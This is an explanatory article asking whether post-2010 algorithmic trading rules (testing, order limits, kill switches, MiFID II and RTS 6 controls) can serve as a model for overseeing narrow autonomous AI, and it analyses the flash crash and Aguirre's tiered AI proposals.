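# Algorithmic trading rules as a model for overseeing narrow autonomous AI

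## What does financial trading have to do with regulating narrow AI?

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures, bonds and other financial instruments, setting at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The programs act faster than any person can follow, and their combined behavior can move a whole market within minutes, as it did in the United States in the "flash crash" of May 2010. After the crash, regulators there and in Europe mostly let firms continue trading by algorithm, provided that the firms test their programs, limit the orders the programs can send, monitor them while they run and can stop them immediately.

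Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. Some AI systems act without human approval of each step, but only within one kind of task, and a few of those tasks are dangerous. Lawmakers can ban such systems, or allow them and require oversight. Trading is one of the few fields where regulators chose oversight years ago, so there is a record to examine.

### Orders, exchanges and the order book

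An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of an instrument. A limit order also sets the highest price the buyer will pay or the lowest price the seller will accept. A market order has no price limit and trades at once against the best prices available. An exchange brings together orders from many buyers and sellers under rules that leave the operator no discretion. A computer matches the orders, usually taking the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

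Limit orders that have not yet found a match wait in the order book. Suppose the book for a share holds offers to sell 200 shares at $10.01 and 400 at $10.02, and bids to buy 300 at $9.99 and 500 at $9.98. A trader who sends a market order to buy 500 shares gets 200 at $10.01 and 300 at $10.02, and the lowest remaining offer is now a cent higher. A market order to buy 5,000 shares would use up both offers and then move on to the next ones, however much higher their prices were. A mistaken order moves the price by using up the orders in the book faster than other traders replace them. Prices can also jump without a large order if traders cancel their offers and leave few in the book.

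Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, using their own money and at prices they set. They earn the gap between the two prices (two cents in the example) but risk the market moving before they can change their quotes, so speed matters a great deal to them. Most investors have no direct connection to the exchange and trade through a broker, a firm that carries out orders for clients. Some brokers let a client send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity, which European law calls direct electronic access.

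### What counts as algorithmic trading

The European Union's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Its definition of algorithmic trading, reproduced in *Article 4 Definitions* by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), covers trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order: whether to start it, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it after it is submitted. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades.

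The same share often trades on several venues. A simple order router takes an order that a trader has fully specified and forwards it to one or more of them. A smart order router may also split the order, or withdraw the unfilled part and send it elsewhere when prices change. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) counts a smart router as algorithmic trading if it determines anything about the order besides the venue, and excludes simple routers.

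Trading still meets the definition when a trader approves each order before it is sent, because the computer has chosen some of the order's parameters. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is not covered, as long as the execution is not algorithmic. On this broad reading, ESMA now regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception.

*Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a study by the Dutch markets regulator, AFM, of firms it supervises, distinguishes execution algorithms from what it calls trading algorithms. An execution algorithm carries out an investment decision that someone else has made. For example, a pension fund that wants to sell a million shares may use one to sell them in small pieces, in step with other traders' volume, so that the sale does not push the price down. A trading algorithm also makes the investment decision.

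MiFID II defines high-frequency trading as a trading technique with three features: infrastructure that minimizes delays, such as a server placed next to the exchange's own; a system that starts, generates, routes or executes orders with no human involved in the individual trade; and a high rate of messages during the day. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2016) describes it more simply as a system that quickly analyzes market data and then sends or updates large numbers of orders within a short time.

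### Aguirre's three properties

Whether such programs resemble the AI systems that worry policymakers depends on how one classifies those systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes sorting AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, thinks the danger is greatest when all three are high. He wants governments to prevent such systems, which he equates with full artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to encourage more limited tools.

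One of the instruments Aguirre proposes in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* is strict liability for systems high in all three properties. Developers and operators would pay for harm even if they had been careful, whereas a company in the United States ordinarily pays only if it was at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, which means that any responsible party could be made to pay for all of the harm, and the parties would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives could face personal penalties, including criminal ones in the worst cases. Developers who qualify for a safe harbor would face ordinary fault-based liability instead.

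*Keep the Future Human* lists the exact conditions in its appendixes. A system can qualify by being weak (roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks), or passive (able to do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification). Aguirre joins these with "and/or", so one is enough. A system can also qualify if its safety is guaranteed, either by a proof or by a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm. In all these cases, the developer prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and a government agency or an auditor it has credentialed must approve the case. Finally, a model qualifies if the computation used to train and run it stays under a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps Aguirre would impose on all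 AI. The developer then need only supply credible estimates.

Alongside liability he proposes licensing in tiers. A month earlier the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) had set out nearly the same ladder. Aguirre writes for himself and not for the institute, and the two versions differ mainly in the evidence that a developer must bring before deployment. (A FLOP, in the bottom row, is a single arithmetic operation.)

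| Tier | Trigger | Before deployment: Keep the Future Human | Before deployment: Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits; national authorities approve | A quantitative assessment that bounds the risk of major harm; national authorities approve |
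| RT-3 | Strong in all three | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus specifications such as a kill switch nobody can remove | Formal (mathematical) verification that the system meets such specifications |
| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibition until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same |

Before training starts, both versions would require registration with a national authority at RT-2 and advance approval of a safety plan at RT-3. The Future of Life Institute is stricter at RT-1, where it wants audits, while Aguirre would only "potentially" require a safety case. It is also stricter at RT-3, where it would accept only a proof. The RT-2 requirements are nearly the same in both versions. The institute compares them to the rule that an American nuclear plant may operate only if government-appointed experts accept a study putting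 the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million.

### Where a trading algorithm falls

Both documents name financial trading bots, along with self-driving cars and robots, as examples of strong autonomy. These bots are also clearly low in generality. A program that quotes prices for one set of futures contracts, for example, can only send, change and cancel orders.

Intelligence is harder to judge. The test is whether a system matches human experts at the tasks it performs best. A market-making program that reprices hundreds of instruments whenever the book changes does something no human expert could do, so it seems wrong to call it weak. But a program that splits a pension fund's order into equal parts and sends one every minute does only what a patient clerk could do. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre lists "an auction bidding bot" among the least problematic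 systems, as autonomous but neither general nor very capable. The order-splitting program belongs with it in RT-1, while the market-making program belongs in RT-2. On a fair reading, most of the algorithms that could do serious damage through their own trading decisions also belong in RT-2.

The liability rules are much more lenient toward the same program. It qualifies for a safe harbor because it is narrow, even though it is neither weak nor passive. The firm may not even need to show that it is narrow. Aguirre's caps imply a size threshold of at most 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and a simple statistical price-prediction model like AFM's example would fall many orders of magnitude below that. The firm could then claim the safe harbor with an estimate of computation and no safety case.

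Neither route depends on how much harm the program could do. Narrowness describes the range of a system's actions, and size describes what went into building it. The damage from a wrong action depends on what the system is connected to, and a trading algorithm is connected to prices that everyone else in the market relies on.

The safe harbor does not release a system from all oversight. In Keep the Future Human, a self-driving car is exempt only from the enhanced liability and remains subject to all the regulation that already applies to it. Aguirre adds that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public, and that once regulation exists, complying with it can become the safe harbor. He says that systems combining two of the properties carry higher risk and "will require major efforts to manage". He does not call tools inherently safe, only not inherently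 unsafe, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

### The argument from trading

What would those efforts look like, and would they work? Someone who believes that they would can point to trading, where regulators have been making efforts of this sort since the flash crash. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Trading algorithms belong to the class of narrow autonomous systems that can do great harm.
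2. The harm they do has stayed within tolerable bounds.
3. Oversight kept it there.
4. The conditions that made this oversight possible also exist in other domains.

If all four premises hold, added oversight can contain other dangerous narrow systems, and prohibiting them is unnecessary. Each premise can fail without the others. Markets might have stayed tolerably safe because firms fear losing their own money, in which case the rules contributed little. Or the rules might work well because of something peculiar to markets, in which case a regulator of laboratory software would learn nothing from them. Assessing premises 2 to 4 requires evidence about crashes, rules and institutions, while premise 1 depends mostly on what trading algorithms are.

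### Do trading algorithms belong to the class?

Most trading algorithms are autonomous, but MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading also covers programs that need step-by-step approval, such as one that proposes a price and waits for a trader to press a key. High-frequency trading is clearly autonomous, because the absence of a human from individual trades is part of its definition. Execution algorithms are an intermediate case. A person decides to sell, and the program then makes many smaller decisions that nobody reviews one by one. They should count as autonomous in a comparison with AI, since those smaller decisions are the ones that reach the market.

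Trading algorithms are also narrow. The models that AFM examined relied mainly on the order book's state and activity, and did not analyze the companies or economies behind the prices. The algorithms they fed could take only a limited range of actions. ESMA likewise describes an algorithm as specific to its context, and perhaps tied to particular instruments, venues or strategies.

Trading algorithms fit the criterion of great harm less well. ESMA treats erroneous orders as a danger to the stability of markets, not just to the firm that sends them, but the harm is lost money and shaken confidence. Aguirre's own example of a narrow system that deserves extra scrutiny is an expert in virology, whose failure could kill people. Trading algorithms are among the milder members of the dangerous class, so success in regulating them would be weaker evidence that the same approach works for more dangerous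 systems.

A more basic objection is that most trading algorithms are not AI. For Aguirre, an ordinary program is a list of instructions, whereas an AI system learns from data or experience to perform tasks without being told how. Financial law does not require a trading algorithm to learn. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* gives the version Britain kept of the regulation that fills out the MiFID II definition. Under that regulation, a system has limited human intervention if it makes decisions "according to pre-determined parameters", so even a program that just sells 100 shares every minute until none are left qualifies.

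It is hard to say how many of the programs in use are of this fixed kind. According to a report on AI in trading relayed by the trade publication Global Trading, most algorithmic trading at banks and large market makers still runs on fairly transparent rules-based models. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, takes a similar view in *AI in Trading* (2026). It says finance pioneered the use of statistics and machine learning, but more advanced AI remains "relatively nascent" in markets.

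In the Netherlands, by contrast, four major proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money, use machine learning in 80% to 100% of their algorithms for liquid, standardized instruments, according to AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. The regulator gathered its findings in 2022 through surveys and interviews, and it warns that they do not represent high-frequency trading in general. The learned model only predicts a price, which a trading algorithm then uses. AFM found no reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best, although some firms said they might use it in the near future. The algorithms were also not newer AI agents, which are built on general language models and choose their own sequence of actions.

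So the objection is right about a large share of the programs, but it does little to weaken the premise. Whether a program learns does not change the danger, since a faulty fixed rule can empty an order book as fast as a neural network can. Learning also matters little for Aguirre's classification, because he defines narrow AI as about as predictable as ordinary software and just as confined to its task, and his tiers have no separate category for software that follows fixed rules. European supervisors also apply one set of rules to both. ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor its detailed rules for trading firms specifically address AI, while the EU's AI Act currently leaves AI-based trading off its list of high-risk uses. A firm that trades with a neural network therefore has much the same duties as one that trades with a list of instructions.

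Learning does affect whether those duties work. Testing a fixed program gives a firm evidence of how it will behave the next day, but that evidence is weaker if the firm retrains its model overnight. ESMA advises firms to consider testing again after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Premise 1 holds if the class is narrow autonomous systems. If the class is narrow AI, it holds only for part of the market, and what regulators learned from fixed programs applies less as more of a system's behavior comes from training.

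## What happened in the flash crash of 2010?

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% within a few minutes and then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. At the worst moment, some investors sold shares in large companies for one cent each. Two federal agencies investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. Their staffs issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within two weeks. The agencies' official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), followed in September.

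The crash began in one futures contract, the E-mini S&P 500, which trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Each E-mini contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $56,000 at that day's close. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis as a hedge, because the seller makes money if share prices fall.

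### The afternoon minute by minute

The European debt crisis had unsettled investors since the morning, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 2.5%. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini order book had also shrunk, from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion, according to the September findings.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The agencies did not name the company, but Reuters identified it as Waddell & Reed, which would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The company had sold as many E-minis in one day only once in the preceding year.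 That time it combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between related instruments. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and simultaneously sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 and trades like a share. This passed the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market. The high-frequency traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their risk. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes.

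By then few traders wanted to buy E-minis and keep them, so the high-frequency traders bought and resold contracts among themselves, which the agencies' staffs compared to a game of hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, while their combined holding grew by only about 200. The price fell a further 1.7% in those seconds. At 2:45:28 the waiting bids totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's total.

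At that moment Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard on the exchange, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It guards against chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic pauses trading when the waiting stop orders would move the price beyond a set range, six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and new buyers arrived. Trading resumed at 1,056.75 and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes, CME's chief executive told the agencies' advisory committee (Donohue (2010), in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*). The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, as the market rose.

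Many individual shares were still falling. Large price moves had automatically paused many firms' trading systems, and people at those firms then had to decide whether the prices were real and how much risk to take. Some market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others withdrew. Often the only bids left were stub quotes, which are placeholder prices such as one cent. Market makers posted them to meet a duty to quote and never expected to trade at them, but any market order to sell was now filled at those prices.

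Procter & Gamble fell from above $60 to $39.37 at 2:47:15, and the consulting firm Accenture fell from near $40 to one cent at 2:47:54, according to a note by CME Group, the exchange's parent company. At the other extreme, some buyers paid $100,000 for a share.

Slides that the SEC (2010) prepared for a meeting with the CFTC later in May show how far the main indexes moved from the previous day's close:

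| Index or instrument | 2:00 | 2:40 | Low, 2:45–2:47 | 3:00 | 4:00 (close) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.78% | −4.35% | −8.58% | −4.90% | −3.30% |
| S&P 500 fund (SPY) | −1.81% | −4.45% | −10.12% | −5.05% | −3.37% |
| Dow | −1.51% | −3.91% | −9.16% | −5.00% | −3.26% |
| E-mini | −1.78% | −4.43% | −9.18% | −5.12% | −3.48% |

Most shares moved roughly with the indexes. According to the preliminary findings, about 86% of securities fell no more than 10% below their 2:40 price. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities, out of about 7.1 million trades between 2:40 and 3:00. Almost 70% of the 326 securities were exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. An investor who sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37 could not get the sale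 cancelled, because that price was less than 40% below the 2:40 price.

### The volume feedback loop

A rule that ties selling to recent volume fails when the volume comes from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The rule seems cautious because a busy market can usually absorb more selling.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program sells each minute 10% of the number of contracts traded in the minute before, and everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute. The program starts by selling 1,000 contracts. If the buyers keep them, total volume rises to 11,000, and the program sells 1,100 in the next minute. Its sales then settle at about 1,111 a minute, because the only change it reacts to is its own small addition to the volume.

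Now suppose fast traders buy each contract and resell it several times within the minute. If every contract the program sells changes hands ten times, its first 1,000 contracts add 10,000 to the volume. The program therefore sells 2,000 contracts in the next minute. Those add 20,000 to the volume, so it sells 3,000 in the minute after that. The table gives its sales for three cases.

| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
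|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,110 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,750 | 1,875 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

Let *f* be the program's share of volume, *N* the volume that other traders would produce anyway, and *m* the number of times each contract the program sells changes hands. If *fm* is less than 1, the program's sales settle at *fN*/(1 − *fm*) per minute. If *fm* is 1 or more, they keep growing until the program runs out of contracts to sell. For a program set to 9%, the threshold is just over 11 trades per contract.

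The extra trading adds no lasting demand. If investors who want to keep the contracts buy only 1,000 a minute, then after four minutes in the last case the fast traders hold 6,000 unwanted contracts, which they have to cut the price to sell. Unless a program has a price limit, it keeps selling however far the price falls.

The staffs of the two agencies concluded that the program sold faster as volume rose, before the market had absorbed its earlier sales. By their figures, it sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and the pause (roughly 2,700 a minute) and the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterward (nearly 6,700 a minute). Most of the acceleration therefore came after the price had begun to recover. The figures support the claim that the rule made the program speed up, but they don't show how much this deepened the fall.

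### The dispute over causes

In the official account, the sell program set off the crash in an already fragile market, and high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs then spread it. The staffs did not claim that the program would have had the same effect on a calm day. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). He pointed to bad news from Europe, disappearing buyers and the program, after which, he said, "the markets went into shock".

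Economists, some of them on the CFTC's staff, studied how the high-frequency traders behaved. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that link every E-mini trade to an account, and sorted the accounts by how they traded. Sixteen of more than 15,000 counted as high-frequency traders. These accounts bought and sold in large amounts but rarely held much at once. The study's emphasis shifted over several versions. In 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but worsened it by how they responded to the selling. In the 2017 journal version, they stressed that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

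These findings are compatible. When the bids at the best price are nearly used up, the fastest traders sell to the last of them, and slower traders have to accept a lower price. This usually costs the slower traders a little. On May 6, there were few bids at the next price down, so the same behavior helped push the market lower. A regulator checking these firms' programs for a malfunction would probably not have found one.

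CME objected to blaming the sell program. In its response, quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange called the orders legitimate hedging and noted that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. It also argued that the market's mood was evident well before the program started.

But volume is a poor measure here, because contracts passed back and forth inflate it. It is better to compare the program with traders who mostly bought or mostly sold, whom the staffs called fundamental traders. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were over 40% of that selling and more than the whole gap of 30,000. Without them, fundamental buying would have slightly exceeded selling if everyone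 else had acted the same way. Others would not have acted in exactly the same way, since many of the buyers came in only because prices had fallen. Still, the 1.3% figure greatly understates the program's importance.

Researchers outside the exchange raised other objections. The market-data firm Nanex obtained the mutual fund's trade records later in 2010 and concluded that the program mostly posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which pushes the price down less than selling to waiting bids does. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two economists who also studied the large seller's trades, put more weight on the arbitrageurs, who stopped linking the E-mini and SPY shortly before the worst of the fall. These criticisms weaken the case that the program forced the price down directly, but they do less to weaken the broader claim that it added a large supply of contracts when few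 people wanted them.

CME emphasized the stock market's role in the crash. Its note on the incident shows that E-minis were already rising while Procter & Gamble and Accenture were still falling. The New York Stock Exchange had switched some shares to slower trading, and brokers sent their orders to other venues with fewer buyers. CME has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the times in its note are correct, and they show that the recovery in futures did not immediately restore the market for individual shares. In September the SEC and CFTC staffs found that the exchange's slower trading had not played a dominant role.

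If the official account is even roughly right, the program that set off the crash was a simple execution algorithm with a fixed rule, much like the order-splitting program in Aguirre's RT-1 tier. The danger came from the size of the order, the lack of a price limit and the state of the market, none of which his three properties measure.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In the fall of 2010, manipulation did not seem to have contributed to the crash. CME's chief executive had told the advisory committee in June that the exchange had so far found no improper activity. When the September findings came out, Paul Zubulake, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, said there had been no market manipulation (WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

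In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, at the request of the United States. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them before anyone can trade against them. A trader who places large false orders to sell can push the price down, buy at the lower price and then cancel the orders. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a civil case brought by the CFTC, a court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail plus a year of home confinement.

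According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao used a program on May 6 that placed several large sell orders a few steps above the best price and moved them as the market moved, so that they were unlikely to trade. For more than two hours, these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. He made about $879,000 that day.

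The evidence suggests that Sarao was at most a contributor to the crash. His orders may well have discouraged buyers and added to the shortage of bids, and the CFTC claimed only that they contributed to the conditions behind the crash. But he turned his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall began, and he had used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash. In 2017 the economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor Joseph Grundfest and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin tested the theory that his orders caused the crash against trading data and judged it highly unlikely. They found the data consistent with the official explanation of a fragile market and a large sell program.

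After Navinder Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) stated that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the regulators' September 2010 report, which found that the trouble started in E-mini futures.

Gaps in the data may partly explain why five years passed before anyone charged him. In 2010 the CFTC received a record of every completed futures trade each night, but it was still arranging to receive all the orders. It could request order data for a particular investigation, and it used the E-mini order book to study May 6. But routine surveillance of completed trades is badly suited to finding someone whose method depends on orders that never trade. Regulators also proposed a single record of all share orders and trades. Adam Sussman of the consultancy TABB Group doubted that it would have reduced the damage on May 6,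 but thought it might have let the regulators' staffs finish their investigation in a few weeks instead of five months (The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*).

### Why the market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger

The United States already had circuit breakers that could stop trading in all shares at once. Exchanges introduced them in 1988, after the Dow had lost almost 23% in one day in October 1987. On May 6 they depended on how far the Dow had fallen since the previous close and on the time of day:

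| Fall in the Dow | Time when it reached that level | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Before 2:00 | One hour |
| 10% | 2:00 to 2:30 | Half an hour |
| 10% | 2:30 or later | None |
| 20% | Before 1:00 | Two hours |
| 20% | 1:00 to 2:00 | One hour |
| 20% | 2:00 or later | Rest of the day |
| 30% | Any time | Rest of the day |

The Dow fell by at most 9.16%, so it never reached the first level for halting trading, which was 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the crash began after 2:30 p.m., when a halt required a 20% fall.

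The gap in the breakers' coverage after 2:30 was deliberate. The breakers had stopped trading on only one earlier day, October 27, 1997, when a fall of about 7% closed the market half an hour early. Exchanges and regulators agreed afterward that a loss of that size had not justified closing, and in 1998 they raised the levels that triggered a halt and tried to let the market reach its normal close. The change made needless halts less likely but weakened protection against a sharp fall late in the day.

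The circuit breakers also did not respond to the prices that fell furthest, because they were tied only to the Dow. SPY lost more than 10% of its value, and Accenture lost almost all of its value. CME's own price limits for index futures barred trades below a set level, but the first limit was a 10% fall, which the E-mini did not reach either. CME had abolished a 5% limit in January 2008. That limit might have applied on May 6, but also on many other days, since the E-mini fell by more than 5% on 21 days between that change and the preliminary report.

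The safeguard that worked responded to the order book of a single contract and paused trading in that contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. The timing strongly suggests it helped, although we cannot tell from one event how far the price would have fallen without it.

### Reforms after the crash

The advisory committee's recommendations, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates to February 2011, came after the first American reforms. The main measures in the United States and Europe were:

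- June 2010: pilot program of circuit breakers for individual shares (US)
- July 2010: Dodd-Frank Act's ban on spoofing (US)
- September 2010: pilot program of new rules for canceling trades (US)
- November 2010: Market Access Rule and ban on stub quotes (US)
- July 2011: large trader reporting rule (US)
- February 2012: ESMA guidelines on automated trading (EU)
- June 2012: approval of the "limit up–limit down" plan and new market-wide circuit breakers (US)
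- July 2012: consolidated audit trail rule (US)
- May 2013: High-Frequency Trading Act (Germany)
- May 2014: adoption of MiFID II (EU)
- November 2014: Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (US)
- July 2016: Market Abuse Regulation takes effect (EU)
- January 2018: MiFID II and its detailed rules for algorithmic trading firms, RTS 6, take effect (EU)

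## What must a firm do before its algorithm may send an order?

A firm in the European Union must test its trading algorithm, limit the orders it can send and make particular people responsible for it. The firm does not need a regulator's approval for each algorithm, but its regulator can later ask for evidence. American rules deal mainly with the check a broker must make just before an order reaches the exchange, and regulate the algorithm's development much less.

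Article 17 of MiFID II states the European duties in general terms. A firm that trades by algorithm needs systems that are resilient, have enough capacity and stay within suitable limits. The systems must not send erroneous orders or otherwise contribute to a disorderly market. The details are in RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

A hypothetical broker in Amsterdam has written a program that sells large blocks of shares for clients in small slices. The broker wants to run the program on an exchange in Frankfurt, where it is a member.

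### From design to the first live order

The broker must tell both the Dutch and the German regulator that it trades by algorithm. This notice covers algorithmic trading in general, so a firm that has already given it can add a new algorithm without giving notice again. The Dutch regulator may then ask for a description of the broker's strategies, limits, main controls and tests, either regularly or whenever it chooses. Aguirre's licensing scheme would be much stricter, because the government would have to approve RT-2 systems before deployment.

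Within the firm, a person designated by senior management must authorize each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must also keep its trading desks separate from its risk and compliance staff, so that a trader cannot conceal unauthorized trades. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders. Compliance staff need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but they must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. They also need direct access to the kill switch, or constant contact with someone who has it.

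The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British firms under Britain's version of RTS 6, reviewed ten proprietary trading firms and published the results in 2025. According to Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, compliance staff at some firms knew the technology well and challenged the traders effectively, while those at others lacked the expertise or were not involved enough to do so.

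The broker then runs a conformance test, which checks whether its program interacts with the Frankfurt exchange's matching system as intended and correctly processes the data the exchange sends. Suppose the exchange reports that 400 shares of a 1,000-share order have traded, and the program treats this as a rejection and sends all 1,000 again. The test should reveal the fault. The broker must repeat the test before any material update of the program and whenever the exchange materially changes its systems.

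A program can pass that test and still trade badly. RTS 6 therefore also requires the broker to make sure that the program does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off when necessary. The broker must test the program for these properties in an environment separate from its live trading systems. It can build that environment or use one from an exchange or software vendor, but it is responsible for the testing either way. The only programs exempt from these requirements are those that make investment decisions and leave the execution to people.

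RTS 6 does not list scenarios or set a pass mark. The FCA's review found that some firms ran frequent simulations using historical and hypothetical crises, while others did not consider a wide enough range of market conditions.

Other traders' reactions are especially hard to simulate. If the broker replays a recorded day of trading, the orders in the recording stay the same whatever its program does. The rule that tied selling to volume in May 2010 could easily have looked safe in such a replay, because the danger came from fast traders reselling the contracts the program had just sold. To reveal that danger, a simulation would have had to include traders who did this, so its designers would have had to anticipate the behavior.

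The program must go live within preset limits. The firm caps the number of instruments the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of venues it uses. Our broker might allow the program to trade the shares of five companies on one exchange for two weeks, with no order above €20,000. RTS 6 requires firms to set the limits cautiously and to monitor a newly deployed program more closely, but it gives no figures and no timetable for relaxing them. The FCA found that firms generally began with pilot trades and expanded in phases, although some had not documented the process or made clear who was responsible for it.

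### Changes, stress tests and the annual review

A firm must test its algorithm again after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behavior, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. This includes changing how the program chooses a price, replacing a data feed, raising the threshold at which a control triggers, or even running an unchanged program on a new exchange. The firm must record when it made each material change, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. These records let investigators find out after an accident which version was running and who approved it.

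The broker must also run a stress test once a year at twice its peak load from the previous six months. If it handled at most 4 million messages in a day, it tests with 8 million, and it doubles its highest trading volume in the same way. The rule does not specify whether to measure the peak by the day or by the second, and a system that copes with 8 million messages spread over a day may still fail when 100,000 arrive at once. The test is also easier to pass if the previous six months were quiet. Doubling the load tests capacity but does little to test whether the program makes sensible decisions under load. ESMA accepts that stress testing the whole process, from generating an order to handling the completed trade, is harder than sending many messages, and asks for "a reasonable level of assurance".

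The stress test is part of an annual self-assessment. The firm reviews its algorithms, its lines of responsibility, its plans for system failures and its overall compliance with Article 17, and its risk managers write a validation report. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, audit the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must then fix any deficiencies it found. The appropriate level of detail depends on the nature, scale and complexity of the business, and RTS 6 lists dozens of factors, from the number of algorithms running in parallel to the firm's age.

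RTS 6 does not require the firm to send the report to its regulator, but the regulator can ask for it. ESMA wants the report to state, article by article, whether the firm complies with the rules. The FCA's findings suggest why, since several firms still left out parts of RTS 6 or drew conclusions without linking them to evidence, even though the reports had improved since an earlier review in 2018.

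### The checks on every order

All of this happens before the program trades or at intervals afterward. Pre-trade controls, by contrast, apply to every order a firm's algorithms send, including market makers' quotes. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five types of control, and a firm cannot rely only on the exchange's checks.

A *price collar* blocks an order whose price is too far from a reference price, such as that of the last trade. A *maximum order value* limits how much an order is worth, and a *maximum order volume* limits its number of shares or contracts. Firms need both, because a million shares at 10 cents each are worth only €100,000 but may be more than the market trades in a week. A *message limit* restricts how many instructions the firm sends to place, change or cancel orders. An *execution throttle* counts a strategy's repeated executions and disables the system after a set number,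 until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

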